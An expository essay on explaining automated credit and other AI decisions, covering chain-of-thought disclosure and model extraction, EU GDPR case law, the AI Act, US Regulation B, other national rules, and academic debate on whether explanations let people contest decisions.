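Developers deciding whether to show a language model's chain of thought must consider that showing it could help others copy the model, while hiding it could make outsiders suspicious. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, is a form of extraction, and the reasoning text gives the copy more to learn from than the answer alone. There is some evidence from smaller models that this helps. In an experiment that Oksuz and colleagues describe, training copies of image classifiers to reproduce explanations as well as predictions raised the copies' accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points on two easy image collections and by 7 to 9 points on two harder ones.

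When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought. *Learning to reason with LLMs* gave "competitive advantage" as one reason. OpenAI also wanted to use the raw text for monitoring, so it preferred not to train the model to make that text presentable, and it did not want users to see unpolished text. It acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. Anthropic showed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but warned that this could help people get around the model's safeguards. With its next models, it began to summarise long reasoning.

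In January 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that a rival, the Chinese company DeepSeek, might have distilled its models. Distillation is a standard technique that developers also use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about using it on a competitor's model without permission.

This evidence doesn't show how much hiding the reasoning protects a developer. A rival can still train on the answers, or ask the model to explain each one step by step. Oksuz and colleagues found a similar limit with image classifiers, where attackers who worked out explanations for themselves kept part of the advantage that explanations give.

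If a summary of the model's reasoning about a loan letter does not mention arrears, a loan officer without the raw text cannot tell whether the model ignored them or the summary left them out. Outside researchers cannot check the raw text for hints that influenced the answer, or edit the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. They have to rely on the developer's account of its own product, which is the conflict of interest that Bordt and colleagues describe. Developers could reduce this reliance by giving vetted researchers the raw text under a duty of confidentiality, which would reveal little to rivals.

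### Explanations as a security aid

Some people argue that explanations make systems safer by exposing flaws that attackers would otherwise find first. For example, one explanation showed that a classifier was sorting posts about religion by words such as "Posting" and "Host". Anyone who knew this could have changed the classifier's answers by adding those words to a post. Despite their criticism, Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations are useful for debugging.

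There is also some evidence that explanations help auditors. In *XAudit* (2022), every type of explanation tested significantly reduced the average number of queries needed for an audit. This qualifies the advice to ignore explanations and test the model directly, since an auditor with a limited number of queries could use both. But the worst-case results were much less encouraging, and the study left audits with approximate or incorrect explanations to future research. That gap matters because providers with something to hide are the most likely to supply incorrect explanations.

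The security benefit of explanations comes mainly from showing them to developers and auditors, while outsiders must see them to use them for copying or gaming a model. A lender can therefore give its engineers exact gradients and let an auditor query the model freely, but send each applicant a short list of reasons that would be of little help in copying the model.

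## What the law now requires

In many places, the law requires lenders to give refused applicants some explanation, but the rules differ on what it must cover. Some require information about how the AI system works in general. Others require an account of the system's part in the decision, or the lender's reasons for refusing that applicant.

### The GDPR and the disputed right to explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to organisations that process personal data. Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22(2) makes exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on a contract or on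 consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

Article 15(1)(h) adds a right of access. A person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards for automated decisions, but neither article uses the word "explanation". The Court of Justice of the European Union quotes the recital in its SCHUFA judgment (CJEU (2023)). Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but do not create obligations of their own.

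Scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR created a right to explanation. Goodman and Flaxman (2016) wrote in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* that it would. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, pointing out that the legislators had put the explanation in the recital but left it out of Article 22(3). They also read "logic involved" and "envisaged consequences" to mean how a system works in general, which an organisation could describe before making any decisions. On this reading, the lender could tell every applicant that it considers income and arrears without explaining why it refused a particular applicant.

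Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it, and that it should help that person use their other rights. For example, it is hard to contest a lender's refusal without knowing the reason for it. The Court of Justice eventually took a similar view, after settling which decisions the rules cover.

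### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates credit scores and sells them to banks. A bank refused an applicant a loan because of information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency how it had arrived at the score. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, SCHUFA gave only general information and said the details were secret. Germany's highest civil court had accepted a similar claim of secrecy in 2014, under the law that preceded the GDPR.

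SCHUFA's second defence was that it only produced a number and the bank made the decision. Article 22 applies only when there is a decision about an individual, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The dispute was mainly about whether a score could count as a decision.

The Court ruled in December 2023 (case C-634/21) that a credit score can itself count as a decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would have no duty under Article 15(1)(h) to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally do not know how the agency calculates it.

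The judgment also settled whether people have to invoke Article 22(1), which is worded as a right. Some lawyers thought they did. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) describes the provision after SCHUFA as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation may not make such decisions unless an exception applies, whether or not anyone objects.

"Draws strongly" is open to interpretation. If the lender's staff approve every applicant with a score of 0.6 or more and refuse everyone else, the score determines the outcome and Article 22 clearly applies. If they often depart from the score after reading the file, Article 22 probably doesn't apply. Lenders that want to avoid the rule therefore have a reason to involve a person, but that person must have some real influence over the outcome.

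### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

The second case (C-203/22) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that she was refused despite a good credit score. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had neither provided meaningful information about the logic involved nor properly explained why it could not. Another Austrian court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do.

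On 27 February 2025, the Court recognised a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it reached for the person concerned. This ended the main part of the scholarly dispute. The Court based the right on Article 15(1)(h) and linked it to Article 22(3), because people cannot effectively contest a decision they do not understand.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its judgment, gives the standard. The organisation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used, and how. Because of the word "actually", an explanation that blamed a short employment history the lender's model never considered would fail, however clear it was. The Court therefore requires a kind of faithfulness, but it does not say how to measure it.

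The GDPR requires organisations to communicate in a concise and intelligible form, and the Court held that sending the customer a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step does not meet this requirement. A complete list of a network's weights, which Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher would count as an explanation, would therefore not satisfy the duty to explain.

The Court also suggested that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, but if "result" means the score rather than the decision, it also describes local sensitivity. The Court did not have to choose between the two. Because it offered the idea as one possibility, organisations can still explain decisions in other ways.

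### Trade secrets and other people's data

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's personal data. The privacy objection can be legitimate, since a single score in the earlier example with 40 past loans could expose one borrower's default.

The Court ruled that an organisation that considers the information protected must hand it to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Under the GDPR's preamble, protecting trade secrets should not lead an organisation to withhold all information.

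datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* discusses Section 4(6) of the Austrian Data Protection Act, which as a rule denied access to personal data if disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion, because the interests must be weighed in each case.

This arrangement lets an authority see more than the applicant does. It could, for example, inspect the whole model and then order the lender to give the applicant only the facts used and the change that would have altered the decision. The Court gave no formula for the balance, so results may differ between countries. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, which examines cases from courts and data protection authorities across the EU, finds open questions about the right's scope and content and this balancing.

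### Consumer credit in the EU

The EU now has a more specific rule for loans in Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which governs how lenders assess whether a consumer can repay. Member states had to write the directive into national law and apply it from 20 November 2026. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" offers, but not mortgages.

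If a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also give their own view and ask for both the assessment and the decision to be reviewed. A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer without delay. If the assessment was automated, the lender must also say so and explain how to contest it.

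The directive gives applicants a right to an explanation when a credit assessment "involves" automated processing, even if a loan officer was genuinely involved in the decision. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an applicant may have to show that the decision was solely automated or that the bank drew strongly on a score. The directive also requires the lender itself to give the explanation, so an applicant need not first find out which agency supplied the score.

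### The AI Act: information for the organisation using the system

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, regulates AI systems as products. It places most duties on providers, which develop a system or put it on the market, and on deployers, which use it. Its strictest general rules concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists many of these by use, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

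Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page. Providers must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". Article 13 therefore doesn't clearly require every system to have a method for explaining individual outputs.

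Article 14 covers the people who supervise the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable them to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on that output, and disregard or override it. The article lists "the interpretation tools and methods available" as something to take into account, but it names no specific tool and sets no standard for how well a supervisor must perform.

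Neither article directly entitles a loan applicant to anything. If the lender bought its loan model from a software company, the company would have to give the lender the instructions.

### Article 86: an explanation for the person affected

According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, individuals have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things: the part that the AI system played in reaching a decision, and the "main elements" of that decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

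Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it covers a loan officer who used a score and then decided. The officer might have to say that the model recommended refusal because of low income and arrears, and that the officer agreed after reading the file. It is less clear how far the "main elements of the decision" include the reasons for the model's output. A deployer could argue that it need only say that the score was too low and was decisive. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC calls for an explanation that lets consumers effectively challenge the decision. That standard would bring Article 86 close to the Court's reading of the GDPR and would be hard to meet without giving the reasons for the model's output.

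Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. For consumer loans, the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive will often take precedence. According to an article from the research programme AlgoSoc, the new right may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar one. Article 86 probably adds most in fields such as recruitment and education, where people often make decisions with a system's help and there is no equivalent of the credit directive.

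### When the AI Act's rules start

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the Act to postpone the sections that contain Articles 13 and 14. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The legislators postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

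The amendment does not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so the article has formally applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not list the article separately. It states only that the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027.

Article 86 may have little effect for now, because Article 6, which determines whether a system counts as high-risk, is among the postponed rules. A deployer can argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so it owes nobody an explanation before then. The opposing argument is that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the legislators could easily have postponed it if they had wanted to.

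The transitional rule in Article 111(2) exempts operators of high-risk systems that are already on the market when the postponed rules start, unless the design later changes significantly. The exemption refers to the whole regulation, and "operators" includes deployers, so on its face it also covers the right to an explanation in Article 86. A private lender that starts using a credit model in 2027 might therefore never have to give an Article 86 explanation if the model's design never changes. The amendment's preamble extends the exemption to copies of the same model that the provider sells later. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

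If a court rejected these arguments and held that Article 86 already binds deployers, they would have to explain decisions even though Article 13 would not entitle them to the information they need from providers until December 2027. Until then, they would have to secure that information by contract.

### The United States: specific reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to notify a consumer of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, the notice must either include the reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them.

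Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give its principal reasons. The lender may not say merely that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the required score. "Your score was 0.1 and we require 0.6" would therefore not be a lawful statement of reasons. The official commentary says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

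The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary accepts "length of residence" as a reason, even if the lender does not say that the residence was too short. A notice could name income and arrears without revealing that correcting only one of them would not change the decision. US law requires less here than the Court of Justice, which wants people to understand how an organisation used their data.

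On how to choose the reasons, however, the US commentary is more precise than any of the EU rules. It describes two acceptable methods for credit scoring systems. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. One uses the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing mark, and the other uses the average of all applicants. Suppose a scorecard awards points for income and payment history, and 55 points are enough for a loan:

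| | Income | Payment history |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 10 | 30 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 22 | 35 |
| Average of all applicants | 15 | 38 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, the applicant falls short by 12 points on income and 5 on payment history, so income ranks first. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 5 and 8, so payment history ranks first. The commentary also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results, although the two approved methods can produce different rankings, as they do here.

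The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, addressed opaque models in two circulars. In 2022, it said that a lender could not use an algorithm so complex that the lender could not give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. It warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate those approximations. In 2023, it said that lenders could not tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form if that reason did not reflect the real one. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit because of what they had bought might have to say more than "purchasing history".

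In May 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents, including its two circulars on explaining adverse credit decisions made with complex models. The circulars had said that using an opaque model does not excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that lenders must validate post-hoc explanations. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B remain in force, so lenders must still give such reasons whatever model they use. A court could still reach the circulars' conclusions from the act and the regulation.

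### Colorado: decisions beyond credit

The federal duty to give reasons covers credit, but many automated decisions concern jobs, housing or insurance. In 2024, Colorado passed SB 24-205, a broad law on such decisions. It would have required deployers to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, how much an AI system contributed to it, and what data the system used. Legislators postponed the law and then replaced it in 2026 with SB 26-189, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

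The new law is narrower. It mainly requires telling people about the decision and the role an automated system played in it, and giving them a way to correct wrong data and seek human review. In that respect it is closer to Article 86 of the AI Act than to Regulation B.

### Two rules of a different kind

France has unusually detailed requirements for public authorities. Since 2017, a person subject to an individual administrative decision based on an algorithm can ask for the following: how and to what extent the algorithm contributed to the decision; which data it processed and where they came from; the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights as applied to that person's case; and the operations it carried out. The rule does not cover private banks, but a public body that used the two-feature loan model would have to state the weights for income and arrears and show how they produced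 the score of 0.1.

In 2018, France's Constitutional Council added the condition that an authority must be able to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm handled their case. The authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. This condition restricts the choice of system, whereas most explanation rules let organisations choose a model and then require them to explain it.

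Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, treats explainability as a matter of financial risk. Under its Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, it expects federally regulated banks and insurers to manage the risks of their models, including AI models, from design to retirement, and to put more effort into the riskier ones. They have to consider explainability as part of this work. Only the institution's own staff and its supervisor need to understand the model, so the guideline gives a refused customer no right to an explanation.

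### The rules side by side

| Rule | What someone must explain | To whom | Applies from | Test of quality named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | How the organisation used the person's data to reach the result | The person affected, on request | May 2018 | None, but the account must be intelligible and describe what the organisation actually did |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The credit assessment, its logic and its effect on the decision | The consumer, on request | 20 November 2026 | None beyond "clear and comprehensible" |
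| AI Act, Article 13 | The system and how to interpret its output | The deployer | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | None for explanations |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's capacities, limits and output | The people overseeing it | Same dates as Article 13 | None |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected, on request | Formally 2 August 2026 | None beyond "clear and meaningful" |
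| US Regulation B | The principal reasons for refusing credit | The applicant | 1970s | Partly: accurate reasons, with two model methods for scoring systems |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The decision and the system's role | The person affected | 1 January 2027 | None for faithfulness |
| French rules for public authorities | The algorithm's contribution, data, weights and operations in the case | The person affected, on request | 2017 | None, but a fixed list of contents |
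| Canada's Guideline E-23 | The model, in proportion to its risk | The institution and its supervisor | 1 May 2027 | No single test |

The GDPR, the Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act all use the word "explanation" but do not define it. Regulation B instead requires "reasons", which it does not define either. The French rules specify what an explanation must contain. According to the Court of Justice, the purpose of an explanation is to let people understand and challenge the decision.

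## Whether explanations can do what the law asks of them

Explanations have four different purposes under the rules: helping people understand a decision, challenge it, or improve their prospects, and helping staff and authorities supervise a system. To understand the refusal, the loan applicant whom the lender turned down for low income and arrears needs to know which facts counted and how. To get a loan next time, the applicant needs to know what to change and can take the refusal as correct. To contest the refusal, the applicant has to show that it was wrong. A supervisor needs to know where the model fails across many applicants, and an explanation of one decision reveals little about that.

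The same explanation rarely serves all four. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that advice has to concern things people can change, such as savings, while many unlawful grounds for a decision are things they can't change, such as race or age. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, compared fiduciary duties, the GDPR, and product safety and liability law, and found that each requires different properties of an explanation. Existing methods did not fully meet these requirements, especially those for correctness and confidence estimates.

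### Why describing a model does not show that it is wrong

The most serious doubt concerns contesting a decision:

1. A person who wants a decision overturned needs grounds for thinking it wrong.
2. A post-hoc explanation describes how the model responds to its inputs.
3. The model may respond in just that way whether its decision is right or wrong.
4. A post-hoc explanation therefore does not supply the grounds.

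The refused applicant's Shapley values, 0.4 for income and 0.4 for arrears, would be the same even if the applicant were certain to repay.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, develop this argument formally. They start by separating three decisions that a lender could make:

- right by outcome: approve if the applicant would in fact repay
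- right on the evidence: approve if p(x) > τ
- actual: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

p(x) is the true probability of repayment for someone with facts x, and τ is the lender's threshold. The lender doesn't know p and can't be certain of x, but it has the model's estimate p̂ and the facts on file, x̃. A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the one that is right by outcome, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the one that is right on the evidence. Both standards are based on the lender's own aims, so the applicant does not have to persuade it to adopt new ones.

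Some legal scholars think explanations help because people can compare them with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues consider what follows if that common sense is correct. Suppose a counterfactual explanation shows that a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £20,000 but would approve the same person with £20,100. If two people this similar should get the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but the mistake may be the approval rather than the refusal.

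Or suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan raises the score, when it should lower it. If LIME fits the model closely enough, the model's score must be wrong for some case near the applicant's. That error may not matter. If the threshold for approval is 0.6, for example, someone who scores 0.2 instead of the correct 0.1 is refused either way.

The third pairing involves an anchor, a rule that nearly always leads to the same decision. An anchor might show that the model refuses almost everyone with a certain debt, even though a very high salary should be enough for approval. If enough people have both the debt and the salary, the lender must be wrongly refusing some of them. An applicant certain their own salary was enough would have a stronger case, but would not need the anchor, because the refusal alone would prove the error.

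In each pairing, the explanation reveals at most an error in some case similar to the applicant's. Most models make some errors, so finding one justifies looking further but not reversing the refusal.

### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they think can justify reversing a decision. The simplest is a false fact on file. Suppose the lender refuses someone with sufficient income because it has recorded the arrears of another person with the same name. Correcting the record raises the score from 0.3 to 0.9, so the refusal was wrong by the lender's own rule. For the applicant with low income, correcting the same mistake raises the score only from 0.1 to 0.3, and the lender would still refuse. People therefore need to see the facts on file and find out what the model would do with corrected ones. Freiesleben and colleagues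 call the second "what-if" access, and would limit it to a set of relevant inputs that the applicant chooses.

Another kind of evidence comes from the Rashomon set, the many models that fit the data about equally well. If a lender trains 100 such models and 30 of them would approve the applicant, then

chance that a randomly drawn model is wrong ≥ min(0.30, 0.70) = 0.30

If refusal is right on the evidence, 30 of the models are wrong, and if approval is right, 70 are, so at least 30 are wrong either way. Freiesleben and colleagues regard this as a principled basis for a challenge. It seems a better reason to review the refusal than to reverse it, because the minimum describes how the lender chooses a model, not this particular refusal. It also doesn't count errors that all the models share, such as those caused by faulty training data.

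The last kind is evidence that was not part of the model's input. A student flagged for cheating by software can produce early drafts, and a loan applicant can produce a contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the extra evidence never makes an ideal decision-maker's choices worse on average. In practice the lender has no model that includes the contract, so the lender and the applicant have to argue about how much it matters.

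They think the GDPR already supports these rights. The right to express a point of view could cover new evidence, and under Recital 71 organisations should correct inaccurate data. They also read "explanation" broadly enough to include what-if access and the disagreement between models, which is more than the Court of Justice required in Dun & Bradstreet. They accept that lenders would have to train extra models, reveal something about their systems and answer many letters, but reply that a lender that cannot support a challenge should perhaps not automate the decision.

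### False records and forbidden factors

One objection is that explanations sometimes expose errors. If a lender tells an applicant who has never been in debt that it refused the loan because of arrears, the applicant has strong grounds for a challenge. So does someone who learns that the model would have approved a person of another race. The third premise is true of an explanation taken alone, but people combine explanations with what they know about themselves and the law.

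Huang and Grote examine how far this objection applies. They use a less demanding test than Freiesleben and colleagues, requiring only that a counterfactual show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review.

A counterfactual explanation can reveal that a decision depended on a forbidden factor, if the person receives the right counterfactual. In one example, a company rejects a job applicant called Kenji. The smallest change that would have got him the job is another year of experience, but being white would also have been enough. If the company tells him only the smallest change, he won't learn that race mattered. Combinations of factors also need checking, because a model might reject both white women and Black men but accept a white man with the same record. Checking every combination of three yes-or-no factors takes 7 counterfactuals, and ten factors take 1,023. A model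 that never receives an applicant's race may still discriminate through postcodes, which a counterfactual about race can't reveal because the model has no race input to change.

Even the right counterfactual may not be enough to prove a case. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and was rejected for low-skill service jobs, which led to a lawsuit over personality tests. A challenge would need to show that a better test result would have led to an interview. It would also need to show that the disorder caused the poor result and had little bearing on the work, which no explanation of the model could establish.

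False inputs are easier to find by checking the record than by reading an explanation. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. A counterfactual that mentions the ratio would reveal the mistake, but the bank might send one about something else. Showing Aisha the record takes less work and doesn't depend on which counterfactual the bank sends. An explanation may still be useful when the record has hundreds of entries, since she can use it to decide which ones to check first.

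Counterfactuals can also show that a generally sound pattern does not fit a particular person. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood condition that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can use the counterfactual to dispute the prediction only if he knows all this.

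Huang and Grote therefore want people to choose their own counterfactuals and test a limited number of them on the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. This is close to what-if access, and each answer is a counterfactual explanation. Both papers reject relying on one explanation that the lender picks, so they disagree less than they seem to.

### Scoring methods against the AI Act

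Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to turn the law into a ranking. They inferred from the AI Act which properties each article requires, and gave ten post-hoc methods marks from 1 to 5 for each property. On their reading, an explanation under Article 86 must:

- name the features that influenced the output and no others (faithfulness)
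- stay much the same when the input barely changes, and to some extent resist manipulation (robustness)
- be short (brevity)

Within each group,

group score = Σ (λ × mark / 5) / Σ λ

where λ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial one. The overall score is the average of the groups. A method scores zero if it does the wrong job, such as describing only the whole model when the article concerns one decision. Their marks give these results for Article 86:

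| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules guided by SHAP values) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (a set of varied counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also came first for Articles 13 and 14, and for the technical documentation that Article 11 requires.

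The ranking is only as reliable as its scores, which are based on a reading of the literature rather than new tests. ChatGPT proposed the first set of scores, and the researchers then changed all of them. SHAP's full marks for faithfulness are hard to reconcile with the experiments in which it did little better than guessing at how a model responds to small changes. The same is true of its 4 out of 5 for stability, given that the German Credit applicant's top three reasons changed completely between runs.

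The formula also has a weakness because it averages the marks. Anchors' brevity lifted it to second place despite the lowest possible mark for stability, which Sovrano and colleagues treat as mandatory. They found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not affect the ranking, but they did not vary the marks in the same way. They say a high score does not prove compliance. None of the criteria measure whether the person who receives the explanation can use it.

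### What legal experts made of real explanations

That was the main concern of the lawyers in State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), *The explanation dialogues*. The researchers trained a model on German credit data and explained its decisions with SHAP, DiCE and LORE, which gives one rule for the actual decision and another for the opposite one. Nine legal experts answered a questionnaire as if they were the bank's legal adviser, and the researchers interviewed six legal professionals.

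The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. How well an explanation seemed to comply depended closely on whether it would let customers exercise their rights.

This small study used an invented case and assumed that the bank was honest. It appeared a month before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which might have changed some of the answers. The result is still striking because the participants were specialists in law and AI, and the explanations were meant for ordinary customers. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports similar difficulty among lawyers who were shown texts with the most influential passages highlighted. The lawyers were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, and did not know how to interpret the highlighting.

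### The moral case for a right to explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh has argued that people have a moral right to explanation, whatever a particular statute provides. According to Huang and Grote, she bases this right on an interest in informed self-advocacy. People need to know the rules of the institutions around them well enough to plan their lives, and they need to be able to object when an institution treats them wrongly. Someone who does not know why a lender refused them a loan cannot plan around the lender's rules or object if the refusal was wrong.

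Huang and Grote list several replies to Vredenburgh's argument. Some critics say the right demands more openness from algorithms than anyone expects of human officials. Others doubt that lay people can use the explanations, or that self-advocacy is enough to establish a right. The doubt about lay people does not defeat the argument, but it does affect what people have a right to receive. A list of Shapley values does not help applicants advocate for themselves if they cannot use it, so the argument supports a right to information that people can use, with help if necessary. Vredenburgh herself suggested that case workers could provide that help.

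### Requiring interpretable models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explanations of opaque ones. The best argument for this is that, when the formula is published, an applicant can dispute the rule that the lender applied. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) observes that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation that a different system built. A published formula also lets anyone calculate the score for a corrected record.

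An interpretable model's formula does not show that a refusal was right, so the argument about contesting decisions still applies. However, an interpretable model does make evidence of error easier to find and use.

Interpretable models are usually only slightly less accurate on credit files and other tables, but the gap is often larger for images and text. Language models currently have no fully interpretable equivalent, so a rule that strictly required one would keep them out of high-stakes decisions. Publishing a lender's formula also makes it easier to copy and game, and may reveal information about past borrowers if the lender fitted it to small groups. The lender could avoid these risks by showing the formula only to regulators, but applicants would then lose much of the benefit.

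### Justifying the decision instead

Górski agrees that people refused credit deserve reasons but thinks that technical explanations give the wrong kind. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and what supports it. We expect a judge to give the facts, the law and an argument that connects them. A judge who relies on an expert witness must do more than report that the expert decided, and Górski wants the same from a bank that relies on a score.

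A justification given to the refused applicant might say that a bill of £800 has been overdue since March, that the applicant's income leaves too little for the repayments, and that the lender's policy excludes people in that position. The applicant can then dispute the bill, the calculation or the policy. The lender can still use its most accurate model, and the justification reveals little that would help someone copy the model.

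The weakness of this approach is that a good justification need not be the real reason. The lender could write the same letter even if its model had relied on the applicant's postcode. Górski suggests that language models might draft justifications, constrained by a layer of logical rules, but acknowledges that these models sometimes invent facts. Under Dun & Bradstreet, the lender must describe what it actually did, so someone has to check the letter against the model, which takes staff time and either a faithful explanation or direct tests.

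*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) takes a position between the two, treating explanations as an aid to auditing that cannot by themselves make a decision legitimate. This seems right. A duty to justify decisions would be most valuable where a model relies on a pattern nobody can defend, such as a link between the brand of an applicant's phone and loan default. But it would be valuable there only if the lender could not conceal the pattern by giving a more acceptable justification.

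### Testing, audits and appeals

Regulators could instead judge systems by their results. Bordt and colleagues argue that other mechanisms can often achieve the aims of explanation duties better than post-hoc explanations. If auditors test decisions directly, the model can stay opaque and secret, so this approach sacrifices the least accuracy and security. But auditors may need records of race or health to look for discrimination, which reduces privacy.

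Testing is weakest on individual refusals. A model that is right 95% of the time is wrong about one person in twenty, and nobody can tell from the average whether they are that person. Wrongful refusals are also the errors that tests measure worst, since nobody sees whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid. Huang and Grote object that replacing explanations with independent safety checks, like those for medicines, leaves people with no part in decisions about their own lives.

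Appeals restore some of that part. An applicant can send in a new job contract without knowing anything about the model, and a human reviewer can consider it. But an applicant who doesn't know what counted has to guess what to send, and a reviewer who sees only the score may defer to it, as people often do with an AI's advice. Appeals therefore need some explanation to work well, even if it is only a list of the facts on file and the main reasons.

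### Explanation duties with a purpose and a test

The remaining answer is to keep the duties to explain but state whom each explanation is for and how to tell whether it has worked. The tests below are not hard to describe, though some would be expensive to run.

| Purpose | Recipient | What to provide | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Applicant | Main reasons and how they combined | Can applicants predict the decision in slightly different cases? |
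| Contesting | Applicant, with an adviser | Facts on file, a few what-if queries, a chance to add evidence | How many planted errors do test applicants find and get corrected? |
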